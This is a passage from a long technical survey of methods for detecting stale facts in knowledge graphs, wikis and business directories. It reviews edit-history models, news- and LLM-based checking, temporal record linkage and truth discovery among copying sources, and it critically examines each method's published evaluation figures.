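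An edit history can confirm a prediction only if somebody made the edit. Of 1,000 predictions, about 897 would match an edit and 103 would not. Some of the 103 are false alarms, but others may be outdated fields that editors neglected, which are the fields the system is meant to find. Precision counts both as errors. To tell them apart, someone would have to look up the true values.

*Mining Change Rules* (Lindner, Schumann and colleagues, 2022), also from the HPI group, develops the same idea with a program that finds recurring patterns of change without anyone specifying them in advance. The program found 4,456 rules in four years of changes to a subset of infoboxes, and took 33 minutes to search a year of changes to 48,706 tables of open-government data.

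*Matching Roles from Temporal Data* (Bornemann, Bleifuß and colleagues, 2023) looks for posts that should always have the same holder, such as president of the United States and commander-in-chief. If editors update one and not the other, at least one entry is wrong. Its method reached an average F1 of 0.89 against automatically generated labels. Two posts may have had the same holders by coincidence, and a short history may not reveal this.

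Mass edits can mislead programs of this kind. *WikiWatch* (Cortés Lasalle, Ehrlinger and Naumann, 2025) describes an editor who updated the population figures of 66 of Alabama's 67 counties over two days in August 2010. A second editor reversed 61 of the updates in half an hour and four more later that month. A program that detected the first wave would have flagged the 67th county as missing an update, even though most of the other 66 updates were about to be reversed.

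All these methods need at least one edit to start from. If nobody updates Neymar's page or either club's, the methods have no incomplete set of updates to detect.

### How long events take to reach an infobox

Measuring the delay between an event and its entry requires knowing when the event happened, so Alfonseca and colleagues used infobox properties that are themselves dates. If someone died on 1 March and an editor first entered that date on 3 March, the delay was two days. The measurements come from a copy of Wikipedia made in January 2010.

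| Date entered | Half entered within | 80% entered within | 90% entered within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a person | 2 days | 64 days | 296 days |
| Death of a scientist | 31 days | 396 days | 680 days |
| Military conflict | 6 days | 174 days | 381 days |
| Last broadcast of a television programme | 9 days | 180 days | 474 days |
| Latest release of software | 38 days | 159 days | 285 days |
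| Publication of a book | 143 days | 366 days | 490 days |
| All date properties | 120 days | 541 days | 849 days |

The typical delay for a death was short, but one death in ten took more than 296 days to appear. The first two rows come from different infobox templates, one for people in general and one for scientists, so the gap between them may have causes other than how well known the person was.

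Some of the long delays come from articles that did not yet exist when the event took place, which makes editors look slower than they were. The method also makes them look faster, because it leaves out events that nobody ever entered and events from 2009 that someone entered after January 2010.

Because of these delays, a test that takes its correct answers from the edit history and ends on the day of the latest copy will count many recent changes as no change, even if editors eventually record them all. If events were spread evenly through a year and a researcher copied the database on 31 December, about 46% of the year's events would still be missing, based on interpolation between the published figures for all date properties. For deaths, the share would be about one in six. Waiting another year before making the copy would reduce the 46% to about 21%.

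Alfonseca and colleagues also compared infobox populations for 91 countries with World Bank figures for 2005 to 2009. The median difference was about 2% or less in every year. This is limited evidence that the data was fresh, because many countries' populations grow by only a percent or two a year, so a figure from the previous year would look almost as accurate. The share of these countries with a new population figure in the past year is a more direct measure, and it rose from 58% to 90% over the period.

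The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, reported on a check of German Wikipedia by the *Frankfurter Allgemeine*. Leonhard Dobusch, a professor of organisation at Innsbruck, told the German paper that editors usually improve an article quickly when it suddenly attracts wide interest, but that updating articles as a whole does not seem to work. The paper found that the 99% of articles outside current public attention receive almost 90% of all page views.

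### Changes that nobody entered

If an entity changes but nobody edits its record, it is labeled as unchanged in a test built from the edit history. A model trained on those labels therefore learns to predict which records people will edit. This is close to predicting real change only where editors are thorough, as they seem to be in recording which teams Premier League players belong to.

Suppose a knowledge graph has 10,000 well-known entities and 10,000 obscure ones, and the real-world status of 10% of each group changes in a year. Suppose also that editors record 90% of the changes to the well-known entities and 30% of the changes to the obscure ones.

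| | Well-known | Obscure |
|---|---|---|
| Real changes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Changes in the edit history | 900 | 300 |
| Apparent rate of change | 9% | 3% |
| Stale records left over | 100 | 700 |

A model trained on this history would learn that the obscure entities are three times as stable as the well-known ones. If maintainers used it to decide what to recheck, they would concentrate on the well-known group, where only 1% of records are still stale, and neglect the obscure group, where 7% are. The model could score very well on a test drawn from the same history, because the test would have the same gaps.

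More data from the same source would not correct this. Fifteen years of edits give a precise estimate of how often people update a field, but they don't bring that estimate any closer to how often the fact itself changes. Checking Wikidata against Wikipedia helps only where somebody has updated the article, and the two sites' volunteers are likely to overlook the same subjects.

If the bakery had a Wikidata entry, its history would show an opening date of 2015 and no later change. A program trained on thousands of similar entries would predict that small shops hardly ever close.

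## Programs that test stored facts against text and against the graph

A program can test a stored fact even if nobody has edited the entry. It can search for newer text that contradicts the fact, such as a news story naming a club's new head coach, or judge the fact by the facts around it in the knowledge graph. Researchers tested most of these programs between 2013 and 2024, with tools much weaker than today's language models, but many of the errors came from missing evidence rather than from misreading text.

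### Searching the web for a newer value

Tran and Cao (2013), in *Automatic detection of outdated information in Wikipedia infoboxes*, checked the employee counts in the infoboxes of 100 NASDAQ companies. Their program searched the web for text matching the patterns in which such figures usually appear, and compared the results with the infoboxes. The program was 77% accurate, and 82% of the infoboxes did not have the latest figure.

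A program that called every figure outdated would have been right 82% of the time, but searching could also supply the new number. Listed companies publish their headcounts regularly, so a newer figure was nearly always on the web.

Chuang and Chang (2015), in *Verification of POI and Location Pairs via Weakly Labeled Web Data*, treated each place in a Taiwanese database as a name and an address. Their program searched Google three times for each place, using the name, the address, and both together. It used twelve clues from the results, including the number of hits, the share of the top ten results that contained both name and address, and the age of the newest page that did.

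Twelve students labelled 6,640 pairs by hand, all from addresses with more than one name. They marked 51% as outdated or incorrect, without separating the two. The best classifier was right 61% of the time, ten percentage points better than labelling every pair outdated or incorrect.

In a later paper, Chuang and Chang (2018), in *Detecting outdated POI relations via web-derived features*, reported 95.7% accuracy for addresses with a single name. For addresses with several names, accuracy was 65.8%, rising to 72.8% with *tri-training*. In that method, three classifiers label new examples for each other, and when two agree on an answer, the third learns from it. Agreement between weak classifiers is not very reliable. If each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, two that agree are both wrong with probability

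0.4² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.31

Addresses with several names are hard to judge because the names may all be correct, as in a shopping mall, or may mostly belong to former tenants. When a café moves into a bakery's old premises, both names become attached to the same address. The café is the best evidence that the bakery has gone, but the shared address also makes the bakery's record one of the kind that the program judged least well.

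Cheong's *Sustainable POI Database Maintenance via Outdated POI Verification* (2018) added government business registers, Google Maps data and words that suggest a closure. The best combination reached an F1 of 0.91, about 0.2 above Chuang and Chang's method. Some of these sources record closures directly, whereas hit counts are only indirect evidence.

### Verbs that signal a change

Some verbs describe a change of status, so a program that recognises them could tell which stored fact to update. Wijaya, Nakashole and Mitchell (2015), in *A Spousal Relation Begins with a Deletion of engage*, learned such verbs from edits to Wikipedia. When Kim Kardashian married Kanye West in May 2014, editors added West to the infobox as a spouse. Around the same time, they replaced a sentence in the article about the engagement with one about the wedding. From many such cases, a program can learn that "marry"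 goes with a new spouse and "divorce" with the end of a marriage.

At first the program also associated "marry" with the end of a marriage, because editors often fill in several fields at once. Wijaya and colleagues therefore added rules about which changes normally occur together and which exclude each other. A marriage doesn't usually begin and end in the same edit, so the program stopped treating "marry" as a sign that a marriage had ended.

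The program predicted infobox changes with 88% precision and 76% recall, and did better than a baseline that always chose the most common change. But every revision in the test contained an infobox change, so the program only had to determine which field had changed. The test did not measure how often it would raise a false alarm on edits that left the infobox unchanged.

The test also left out most changes. Only 4,735 (12%) of the 41,139 revisions with a new infobox value or date had an edited verb that linked the person to that value. Wijaya and colleagues suggested applying the verbs to news text, where a reporter may write that someone has resigned before any editor does.

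### Filling in the blank from the news

Heinrich, Huber and colleagues (2023), in *The Currency of Wiki Articles*, used a language model to read the news. Suppose that a wiki still names Liz Truss as Britain's prime minister after Rishi Sunak has taken over. The program hides the name and tries to fill the gap:

1. GPT-3.5 chooses keywords from the rest of the sentence, such as "Prime", "Minister" and "UK".
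2. A search finds news articles from a three-month period that match the keywords.
3. The program cuts the articles into passages of three sentences and keeps up to four that are closest in meaning to the wiki sentence.
4. GPT-3.5 reads the passages and supplies the missing name.

If the answer is "Sunak", the wiki is out of date and the program has found the replacement. Heinrich and colleagues used news archives instead of a web search engine partly because search engines often draw on Wikipedia. With a search engine, the program might have checked Wikipedia against itself.

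They tested it on 543 Wikipedia sentences about football, politics, business and other subjects, favouring facts that had changed since 2018. They looked up the correct answers online in April 2023 rather than taking them from edit histories. One baseline, BERT, a language model trained on text from 2018, got 34% right. It completed "the city …" with "hall" in a sentence about where the most recent Summer Olympics were held. The other baseline was GPT-3.5 without the news.

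| | All 543 sentences | Last changed before 2022 (360, calculated) | Changed since January 2022 (183) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 62% | 84% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 with news | 82% | 90% | 67% |

GPT-3.5's training data mostly ended in September 2021, so it could answer many of the older questions from memory. News helped most with recent changes. GPT-4 scored 84% overall with the same news.

Of GPT-3.5's 97 errors with news, 74 occurred because the program found no passages or none that contained the answer. In 18 others, the model missed evidence in the passages. For example, a headline about Thomas Bartlett's pay as chief executive of American Tower implied that James Taiclet no longer had the job. In the remaining five, an article described past events in the present tense. A model that read the same passages perfectly would have avoided those last 23 errors, but would still have scored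 only 86%.

Accuracy also depended on the amount of news coverage. It was 94% for politics and 67% for business. Sentences with the most coverage scored 91%, while those with none, where the model had to rely on memory, scored 67%.

The results give a rough estimate of how well the program would find stale records, though it was filling gaps, which is a different task. If nobody had edited the wiki since the end of 2021, 183 of the 543 sentences would be stale, and the program would have supplied the right replacement for 67% of them. It would also have given a wrong answer for about 10% of the 360 sentences that were still true, wrongly flagging them. If 5% of sentences were stale, precision at those rates would be 26%. Some wrong answers about stale sentences would also have differed from the stored value and raised a correct flag, but even if all of them had, precision would be only 34%.

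### Language models with search in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines* suggested using search engines to retire obsolete facts from knowledge graphs, for example when a new president takes office. According to the paper, programs could not yet extract facts from noisy web text accurately enough. Four months later, Apple began using language models to update a knowledge graph, though it relied mainly on Wikipedia, a much cleaner source than news or social media.

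*ODKE+* (Khorshidi, Nikfarjam et al., 2025) describes an Apple system that schedules a recheck of an entity when someone edits its Wikipedia page. One language model extracts facts from the page, and a second checks that the text supports each one. The final step ranks competing values using clues such as how often each appears.

The language model's raw output was 91% correct, and the ranked facts were 98.8% correct. People check about 2,000 randomly chosen facts a week, and Apple requires at least 95% to be right. The system adds 150,000 to 250,000 facts a day for high-priority subjects, mostly within two hours, and new facts appear about 50 days earlier than under Apple's older methods.

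The 98.8% is the precision of the facts the system extracts. Khorshidi and colleagues do not report what share of the graph's stale facts the system finds. They also count missing values and corrected errors together with real changes. Their list of commonly stale properties includes date of birth, which can be missing or wrong but can't go out of date.

Because only an edit prompts a recheck, the system also depends on Wikipedia's editors. Facts appear on Wikipedia an average of 69 days before they appear in Wikidata, so Apple can learn of changes sooner by watching Wikipedia. *WINELL* (Gangi Reddy, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of language-model agents meant to reduce the dependence on editors by gathering new information online and suggesting edits to Wikipedia articles.

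A wider search also brings in more old pages. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tests models with outdated pages and with pages that answer a question differing from the original in one detail, such as the role, place or period. For the bakery, such a page might describe another branch with the same name. The researchers judge whether a page is outdated by its publication or update date. They ignore the copyright year at the bottom and the date when a search engine last read the page, since either can make an old page look recent.

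*ProVe*, a program for Wikidata, tests whether the web page that editors cite for a fact supports that fact. It was 87.5% accurate on pages with plenty of text. But if the bakery has closed since a directory page listed it as open in March 2025, that page will still support the record, even if the check is run today. To detect the closure, a program has to look for evidence newer than the record's source.

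Apple's results show that language models can supply correct facts on a large scale, but not how many changes they miss. That could be measured by giving a current model with web search the same 543 sentences, with updated answers, plus a sample of facts that journalists rarely cover. Current models should correct most of the 23 reading errors. The 74 cases of missing evidence are a better test because the result depends on whether anyone has published the answer.

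### Clues, rules and questions to people

News covers only a small part of a knowledge graph. In *Outdated Fact Detection in Knowledge Bases*, Hao, Chai and colleagues (2020) used the facts that news does cover to train a classifier for the rest. They labeled a stored fact as outdated if the news reported a change, such as a new coach for a team, and as current if the news agreed with the graph.

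The classifier used five clues:

- how complete the entity's record was compared with others of its type
- how often people had updated the entity
- how many other entities linked to it
- how often this particular property of the entity had changed
- how long the fact had been in the graph

People then answered questions about the most suspicious facts, such as whether Kevin Durant had left the Golden State Warriors, and the program used logical rules to draw further conclusions from their answers. One rule is that two players with the same current team are teammates. If someone confirms that Stephen Curry and Durant are no longer teammates, at least one of them must have left the team the graph lists for him.

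The rule doesn't identify which player left, so the program raises each player's probability of having moved in proportion to its earlier estimate. Suppose it had given Curry a 10% chance of having moved and Durant a 30% chance, independently. The chance that at least one had moved was 37%, so the new probabilities are 0.10/0.37, or 27%, for Curry and 0.30/0.37, or 81%, for Durant. When a rule has only one condition, the conclusion is certain. The program avoids asking two questions if the answer to one would settle the other, and gives priority to questions whose answers would settle many more facts.

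Hao and colleagues tested the method on 2009 versions of two knowledge graphs, Yago and DBpedia, and treated the 2010 versions as the truth. Ten students answered between 1,000 and 5,000 questions. More than 90% of the facts that the students and rules identified as outdated were outdated according to the 2010 versions.

The baseline was the program by Liang and colleagues that follows an online encyclopedia. Hao and colleagues could not easily obtain the old Wikipedia pages the program needed, so they simulated it by treating as outdated every fact about entities in the news and about active entities linked to them. The simulation's precision stayed below 60%. For instance, if a report said that Barack Obama lived in Washington, it treated every fact about the city as outdated.

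The comparison was uneven because Hao and colleagues measured precision after people had checked the program's suggestions, but nobody had checked the baseline's. The result therefore doesn't show how good the classifier was by itself. With more than 3,000 questions, the method found more outdated facts than the baseline, but Hao and colleagues did not report what share of all outdated facts it found. Differences between the two versions may also include corrections and late additions, as in Wikidata's edit history.

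### DEAN and its artificial outdated facts

In *Deep Outdated Fact Detection in Knowledge Graphs*, Tu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried to detect outdated facts from the graph's structure, without using news or asking people. Their program, DEAN, first gives every entity and relation a list of numbers, chosen so that in each fact, the first entity's numbers plus the relation's numbers come close to the second entity's numbers. It then adjusts each entity's numbers using the facts that involve it, giving some facts more weight than others.

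DEAN also builds a *relations-to-nodes graph*, in which each relation, such as "senator of" or "president of", is a point. The more entities two relations have in common, the stronger the link between them. To learn what distinguishes the relations, DEAN uses *contrastive training*. It makes a copy of the graph with the relations' numbers shuffled among the points, and learns to tell the copy from the original. A classifier then uses the numbers for the entities and relations to label each fact as outdated or current.

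Tu and colleagues call a fact outdated if the relation between the same two entities has changed, as when Joe Biden went from senator to president of the United States. This definition leaves out many ordinary changes, such as a footballer's move to a new club, where the relation "plays for" stays the same but the club changes. Tu and colleagues suggest covering such changes in future work.

They had no dataset of outdated facts, so they created artificial ones by taking a fact from an existing graph and adding another relation between the same two entities. They chose this relation at random from those that either entity had elsewhere. These additions made up about 20% of the data. The program had to recognise relations that did not belong, most of which had probably never been true. Two of the six datasets come from WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings, and these relations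 hardly change from year to year.

Tu and colleagues built baselines by attaching the same kind of classifier to each of seven existing methods of turning a graph into numbers. About 80% of the facts were current, so a program that called every fact current would score about 80%.

| Dataset | Best baseline accuracy | DEAN accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WN18 (word meanings) | 77% | 81% |
| WN18RR (word meanings) | 72% | 73% |
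| FB15K-237 (general facts) | 76% | 96% |
| Kinship (family relations) | 70% | 80% |
| UMLS (medical concepts) | 82% | 92% |
| Nations | 72% | 79% |

DEAN beat the baselines on every dataset, but it clearly beat the constant answer on only two. Tu and colleagues also report F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.98, which look better because they were calculated with current facts as the class to detect. Calling every fact current would score about 0.89 on that measure and find no outdated facts.

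The published figures for the Kinship data also conflict. A precision of 93.4% and a recall of 92.8% imply that at most 14% of the answers were wrong, but the reported accuracy of 80.3% implies that almost 20% were.

### Can the graph show that this fact changed?

Four of Hao and colleagues' five clues describe an entity or property that tends to change, and the fifth is the fact's age. A high score means that this kind of fact often goes out of date. As with scores based only on elapsed time, two bakeries with identical clues get the same score, even if one has closed.

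Such clues can still rank facts well. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of language models to find facts that had changed after each model's training data ended. On six models, the classifier scored between 0.80 and 0.93 at ranking changed facts above unchanged ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The models could not have read about these later changes, so the classifier was presumably recognising facts that were likely to change. A high ranking score therefore does not prove that a program has detected any particular change.

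The best reply to this objection is that someone may already have updated a related fact. Suppose that 10% of the bakeries in a graph have closed since anyone last checked them, and that a new business now appears at the same address for 60% of the closed bakeries but only 2% of the open ones, which share their premises with it. Finding a new business at a bakery's address multiplies the odds of closure by 30, from 1:9 to 30:9, so the probability of closure rises from 10% to 77%. If no new business appears there, the probability falls to about 4%.

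In this case the graph does provide evidence about an individual bakery, but that evidence came from whoever recorded the café. The graph only made it possible to apply it to the bakery's record. Hao and colleagues' rules likewise apply one person's answer to other facts, and they would spread a wrong answer just as easily.

The reply also requires dates. If a graph lists a bakery and a café at one address and doesn't record when each entry was last confirmed, the café could be the older business. DEAN has this problem because Tu and colleagues deliberately ignore time and allow an outdated fact and its replacement to coexist. The program would have to work out from the graph's structure alone whether Biden was a senator before or after he was president.

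A fair test of the graph would compare facts of the same kind and age, some of which had really changed, and measure whether the surrounding facts helped to tell the changed facts from the unchanged ones. It would also need cases in which nobody had updated the surrounding facts. If the bakery has closed but its premises are still empty, there is no café to record, and the calculation lowers the probability that the bakery has closed from 10% to 4%.

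## Matching records of the same entity over time and comparing sources

A new record can correct an old one only if both describe the same entity. Suppose a 2019 directory lists a John Smith on Elm Road, and a 2024 directory lists a John Smith on Oak Street. He may have moved, which would make the 2019 record stale, or these may be two different people, and both addresses may still be correct.

If a program links the records of two different people, it records a move that never happened and replaces a correct address with a stranger's. An election office may then wrongly conclude that a voter has moved away. If the program fails to link two records of the same person, it misses a real move and leaves the old address in the database as current.

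The chance that records with the same name at different addresses refer to the same person depends on how common the name is. Suppose the city has 50 John Smiths, and over the five years a fifth of them move within the city and five more arrive from elsewhere, so 15 John Smiths are at new addresses. The man from Elm Road has a one-in-five chance of being among them, so the chance that he is the one on Oak Street is 0.2/15, or about 1%. If only one resident has the name, and newcomers arrive in the same proportion, the chance is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 67%.

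Ordinary record matching ignores dates. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Regression classifier for Improved Temporal Record Linkage*, describe the usual steps. A program puts the records into a common format and groups roughly similar ones into blocks, so that it doesn't have to compare every pair. Within each block, it scores pairs by how similar their names, addresses and other details are, and links those that score above a threshold. If someone has changed both surname and address, their new record will score low against their earlier one, and the program may link the earlier record to a different person who has the old surname or address.

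### Time decay

*Linking temporal records* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the problem with twelve papers by three computer scientists, taken from the DBLP bibliography. The first, Xin Dong, published from a polytechnic in 1991. The second, who later signed as Xin Luna Dong, moved from the University of Washington to AT&T Labs. The third, Dong Xin, moved from the University of Illinois to Microsoft. A program that requires both name and employer to match will treat each of the two who moved as two people, and one that relies on names alone may merge all three into one.

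Their remedy is to let the weight of each detail depend on the time between the records, using two probabilities:

- *Disagreement decay* is the probability that an entity changes its value for an attribute, such as its address, within a given time.
- *Agreement decay* is the probability that two different entities share a value within that time.

Disagreement decay is one minus the attribute's survival function. It stays at 0 for a date of birth and rises towards 1 for an employer, so a difference in employer counts less against a match as the time between records grows. Agreement decay makes a shared value count less towards a match after a long gap. This matters for shops, because a bakery and the café that replaces it have the same address at different times.

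The similarity of two records is a weighted average:

score = sum of (weight × similarity) / sum of weights

The weight is 1 minus the agreement decay where the two values are alike, and 1 minus the disagreement decay where they differ.

Take a 2004 paper by Xin Dong at the University of Washington and a 2009 paper by Xin Luna Dong at AT&T Labs. Li and colleagues suppose that the names have a similarity of 0.9 and the employers 0. Over five years, they assume an agreement decay of 0.05 for names and a disagreement decay of 0.9 for employers. The name then has a weight of 0.95 and the employer 0.1, so the score is

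(0.95 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0) / (0.95 + 0.1) = 0.81

which is just above the threshold of 0.8 for a match. With equal weights it would be 0.45. If the papers were only a year apart and a tenth of researchers changed employer in a year, the employer would have a weight of 0.9 and the score would be about 0.46, so the program would keep the records apart.

The increase from 0.45 to 0.81 is larger than the passage of time justifies. Two different people will nearly always have different employers. If the same person would also have a different employer 90% of the time after five years, the difference is almost no evidence either way. It isn't evidence for a match, but reducing the employer's weight makes the result depend almost entirely on the name. In the DBLP example, every record then scores highly against the 1991 paper, and an ordinary matching program merges all three people. The method also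 uses one agreement decay for all names, so a shared rare name gets no more weight than a shared common one like John Smith.

To learn disagreement decay, a program needs past records that someone has already matched correctly. It counts how long each value lasted, separating stays that ended from stays still in progress at the last record:

disagreement decay over time *t* = ended stays of length *t* or less / (all ended stays + unfinished stays of length *t* or more)

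Including unfinished stays reduces the error from counting only the gaps between changes, as in the curve for footballers' transfers. But an unfinished stay drops out of the calculation once *t* exceeds its length. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, one person has left two employers, after five years and four, and another has been with the same employer for seven years. The formula gives a decay of 0.67 at seven years and 1 at eight. From then on, the program treats a change of employer as certain, although one of the two people has never changed employer.

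### Using the order of the records

Examining all the records in date order gives better evidence than comparing them in pairs. People rarely alternate between two employers for years, so if papers under the same name switch back and forth between Washington and Illinois, they probably have different authors. If the papers from one employer stop before those from the other begin, a single author may have moved.

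The newest record can also be out of date. Dong Xin published from Microsoft in 2008, but a 2009 paper still gave Illinois as the address, presumably because papers take time to appear. A program that took the newest record as current would have wrongly concluded that Dong Xin had moved back to Illinois.

Li and colleagues show how this one paper causes errors in a program that reads the records in order and assigns each immediately. The program has just read a record of Dong Xin at Microsoft, so Illinois is a poor match for that author. It assigns the paper instead to Xin Dong, who arrived at Washington five years earlier and might well have moved since. When the program reaches the AT&T papers, they no longer match Xin Dong, whom it now places at Illinois, so it creates a new person for them and misses Xin Dong's real move to AT&T.

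A more cautious version keeps several possible owners for each record and decides at the end. It groups Xin Luna Dong's records correctly but splits Dong Xin into three people. The final version starts from that result and compares each record with groups that begin later as well as earlier. It also lowers the score of a record that is far in time from the rest of a group. This recovers all three careers and puts the late Illinois paper in the right one.

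They tested the method on 1,871 patent records for 359 inventors, filed between 1978 and 2003. With decay added, an ordinary matching program found many more of the true matches, but its precision dropped a lot. With time-ordered grouping as well, precision was above 0.9, recall was above 0.8, and F1 was 11% to 27% higher than for the ordinary methods.

A harder test used papers by people named Wei Wang. DBLP's staff had sorted 302 of these papers among eighteen authors, and on those papers the method reached a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97. It identified only five of the authors' ten changes of employer.

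Both results are possible because precision and recall here count pairs of records, not moves. Suppose an author has twenty papers from one university and one from the next. The 21 papers make 210 pairs. If the program assigns the last paper to somebody else, it loses 20 pairs and still has a recall of 90% for that author, but it has missed the only move. Li and colleagues found that four of the five missed moves involved an employer with very few papers. This is a serious weakness for finding stale records because a recent change usually appears in only one or two records.

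When run on all 738 Wei Wang papers, the method added 124 unsorted papers to the eighteen authors. A hand check found 63 of these right and 61 wrong, though precision over the enlarged set was still 0.94. A change of employer would show in an author's new papers, and the method was wrong about nearly half of the ones it added.

### What an entity is likely to change into

Disagreement decay gives the chance that a value has changed but not its likely new value. Hu and colleagues describe several later models that add such detail. A 2014 model by Chiang and colleagues learns how likely an old value is to return, as when someone goes back to a former employer. Another from the same year first groups the records that are easiest to match, then compares the groups' histories to determine which to merge.

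A 2015 model by Furong Li and colleagues learns which values tend to follow which. For example, a technician may become a manager, so a technician's record matches a later record for a manager better than one for an unrelated job. According to the group's National University of Singapore project page, *Building Entity Profiles over Time*, the program also considers how up to date each source is. It first groups records from the freshest sources, then adds records from the others. A slow directory might still list someone as a technician two years after their promotion, and a program that didn't account for the delay could treat this as a demotion or a second person.

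Hu and colleagues' own model lets one attribute affect how quickly another decays. For example, it can learn different rates of surname change for men and women. On real data, it generally found more true matches than earlier methods. A program that matches shop records could similarly let the type of business affect how readily it accepts a new address, since a food van moves more often than a bakery. Where there are too few matched histories to learn from, a language model could probably supply these rates of change, as one supplied lifetimes for PreSIST.

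Matched histories take a lot of work to prepare, and Christen and Gayler tried in 2013 to reduce the need for them by retraining the model on its own matches. But if the model wrongly matches several pairs of records from different people, it will overestimate how often people move, and will then accept other doubtful matches more easily.

The published scores are hard to compare because researchers use different extracts from the same bibliography. *Developing a Temporal Bibliographic Data Set for Entity Resolution*, a paper that proposes a larger test set, lists extracts of 738, 3,572 and about 100,000 records. All of them cover people whose publications each create a dated record. If a researcher moves to a job where they don't publish, the program has no new record to match, and the old employer remains the latest on record.

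### Judging sources by how they fail

Once a program knows which records describe the same entity, it still has to decide which to believe. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, point out that a source can be wrong today for quite different reasons. It may publish errors, never notice some changes, or notice them late. They measure each fault separately, using a source's past updates:

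- *Coverage* is the share of real changes that the source eventually records.
- *Exactness* is one minus the share of opportunities for error in which it records a wrong value.
- *Freshness* is how quickly it records the changes that it does catch.

These measures help determine whether a conflict comes from an error or from a change, which belief revision and update leave open. If an exact but slow source still lists the bakery as open, it most likely hasn't caught up. The same listing from a fast source with high coverage is good evidence that the bakery is still in business.

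Dong and colleagues collected Manhattan restaurant listings from twelve websites weekly for eight weeks in early 2009. The table shows five of the sites. Freshness here is the share of a site's recorded changes that it recorded in the same week they happened. The last column is out of 280 restaurants that had closed.

| Site | Coverage | Exactness | Freshness | Closed restaurants still listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
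| MenuPages | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 35 |
| ActiveDiner | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 81 |
| TimeOut | 0.42 | 0.996 | 0.64 | 45 |
| TasteSpace | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 123 |
| DiningGuide | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 52 |

All twelve sites had an exactness of at least 0.90, but their coverage ranged from 0.10 to 0.66. Most errors in the listings therefore came from changes the sites had missed rather than from false information. ActiveDiner was the freshest site but still listed 81 closed restaurants, because freshness ignores changes that a site never records. A site can update its popular entries within days and leave the rest untouched for years.

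### Why ten copied listings are one witness

Websites often copy from each other, so a majority vote among them is unreliable. Dong and colleagues give an invented example in which five sources list the employer of a researcher called Halevy, who moved from the University of Washington to Google in 2005.

| Source | Latest value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | Own research, 2007 |
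| 2 | Google | Own research, 2005 |
| 3 | Washington | Copied from source 1, 2006 |
| 4 | Washington | Copied from source 1, 2005 |
| 5 | Washington | Copied from source 3, 2007 |

Three sources list Washington and two list Google, so a majority vote picks Washington. But all three Washington entries were copied from source 1, which has since corrected its own entry. With the copies excluded, Google wins by two to zero. Source 5 correctly listed Google in 2005 but replaced it with a wrong value when it copied again in 2007, so one of the newest updates in the table is wrong.

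Ten copies of a listing are no stronger evidence than one, as with repeated misses that share a cause. If directories always list an open bakery and still list a closed one half the time, ten listings from independent checks multiply the odds that the bakery is open by 2^10, or 1,024. One checked listing and nine copies of it only double the odds.

Few sites disclose that they copy, so a program has to infer it. A site that regularly updates after another may just be slow, so Dong and colleagues look for coincidences that would be unlikely between independent sites. Two sites may make the same mistakes, or may both cover few restaurants but make nearly the same updates at about the same time. One may also adopt a value from the other after the value has stopped being true. The program estimates week by week whether a site is independent, copying, or a copier that is collecting its own data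 that week. It uses a *hidden Markov model*, a method for inferring a sequence of unseen states from the observations each state tends to produce.

Measuring a site's quality requires knowing when restaurants really opened and closed, but working that out requires knowing which sites to trust. The program starts with rough guesses, then recalculates site quality, copying between sites and restaurant histories in turn until the histories stop changing. In the Halevy example, this takes four rounds and gives the right date for the move. Dong and colleagues have no proof that the process always settles, though it did in their tests when there were many more changes than sources.

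The program inferred copying in 12 of the 66 possible pairs of restaurant sites. Nobody could confirm the copying directly, but some evidence supported it. One suspected copier, FoodBuzz, wrote its addresses in several styles and added restaurants after they had closed. In simulations where every source was very good, the sources all looked alike, and the program sometimes mistook an independent source for a copier.

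Looking for copying can also make the search for true values ten to a hundred times slower, according to *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015), which proposes a faster algorithm. Researchers still work on methods based on hidden Markov models. *Reliable truth discovery for dynamic and dependent sources* (2026) tests three such methods on three real datasets and finds them all more accurate than earlier ones.

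### Phoning the restaurants

Among 5,269 restaurants that at least two websites had listed, Dong and colleagues identified 467 that had disappeared from at least one site or been labeled "closed" there. They telephoned all 467 and found that 280 had closed. The other 187, or 40%, were still in business, so a disappearance from one website was weak evidence of closure.

| Rule for calling a restaurant closed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
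|---|---|---|---|
| Any site dropped it | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| At least two sites dropped it | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Majority vote | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Source quality | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Source quality and copying | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Google Maps | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Treating a restaurant as closed only after a second site dropped it gave reliable results but missed two-thirds of closures. Weighting sites by their quality avoided most of those misses. Majority voting does reasonably well on this test only because the test covers closures. Most restaurants appear on just a few of the twelve sites, and the vote treated each absence as evidence that the restaurant didn't exist, so it concluded that only 1,192 of the 5,269 had ever existed. Google Maps still listed 228 of the 280 closed restaurants, though that was in 2009.

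Allowing for copying improved F1 by only 0.01. It helped more in simulations where values could change many times and there were 80 copiers. There, the full method reconstructed histories with 69% less error than a majority vote did. When the question is only whether something exists, sources have fewer distinctive mistakes to share, so copying is harder to recognise. In those simulations, allowing for copying without also measuring quality sometimes made the results worse.

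The recall figures have a more basic limit, because only restaurants that had dropped out of at least one site got a phone call. This is why the first rule has perfect recall. If 2% of the 4,802 restaurants that every site had kept had also closed, there would be another 96 closures, and the best method's recall would fall from 0.87 to about 0.65.

The precision of 0.86 also applies only to restaurants that at least one site had already dropped, and 60% of those had closed. Still, this is one of the few tests in the field whose correct answers came from contacting the places themselves rather than from another database.

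### Finding the latest value without dates

Dong and colleagues' method requires a record of when each source changed its entry, but many databases hold several values for one entity without reliable dates. Fan, Geerts and Wijsen (2012) show in *Determining the Currency of Data* that one can sometimes deduce which value is the latest from what the values mean.

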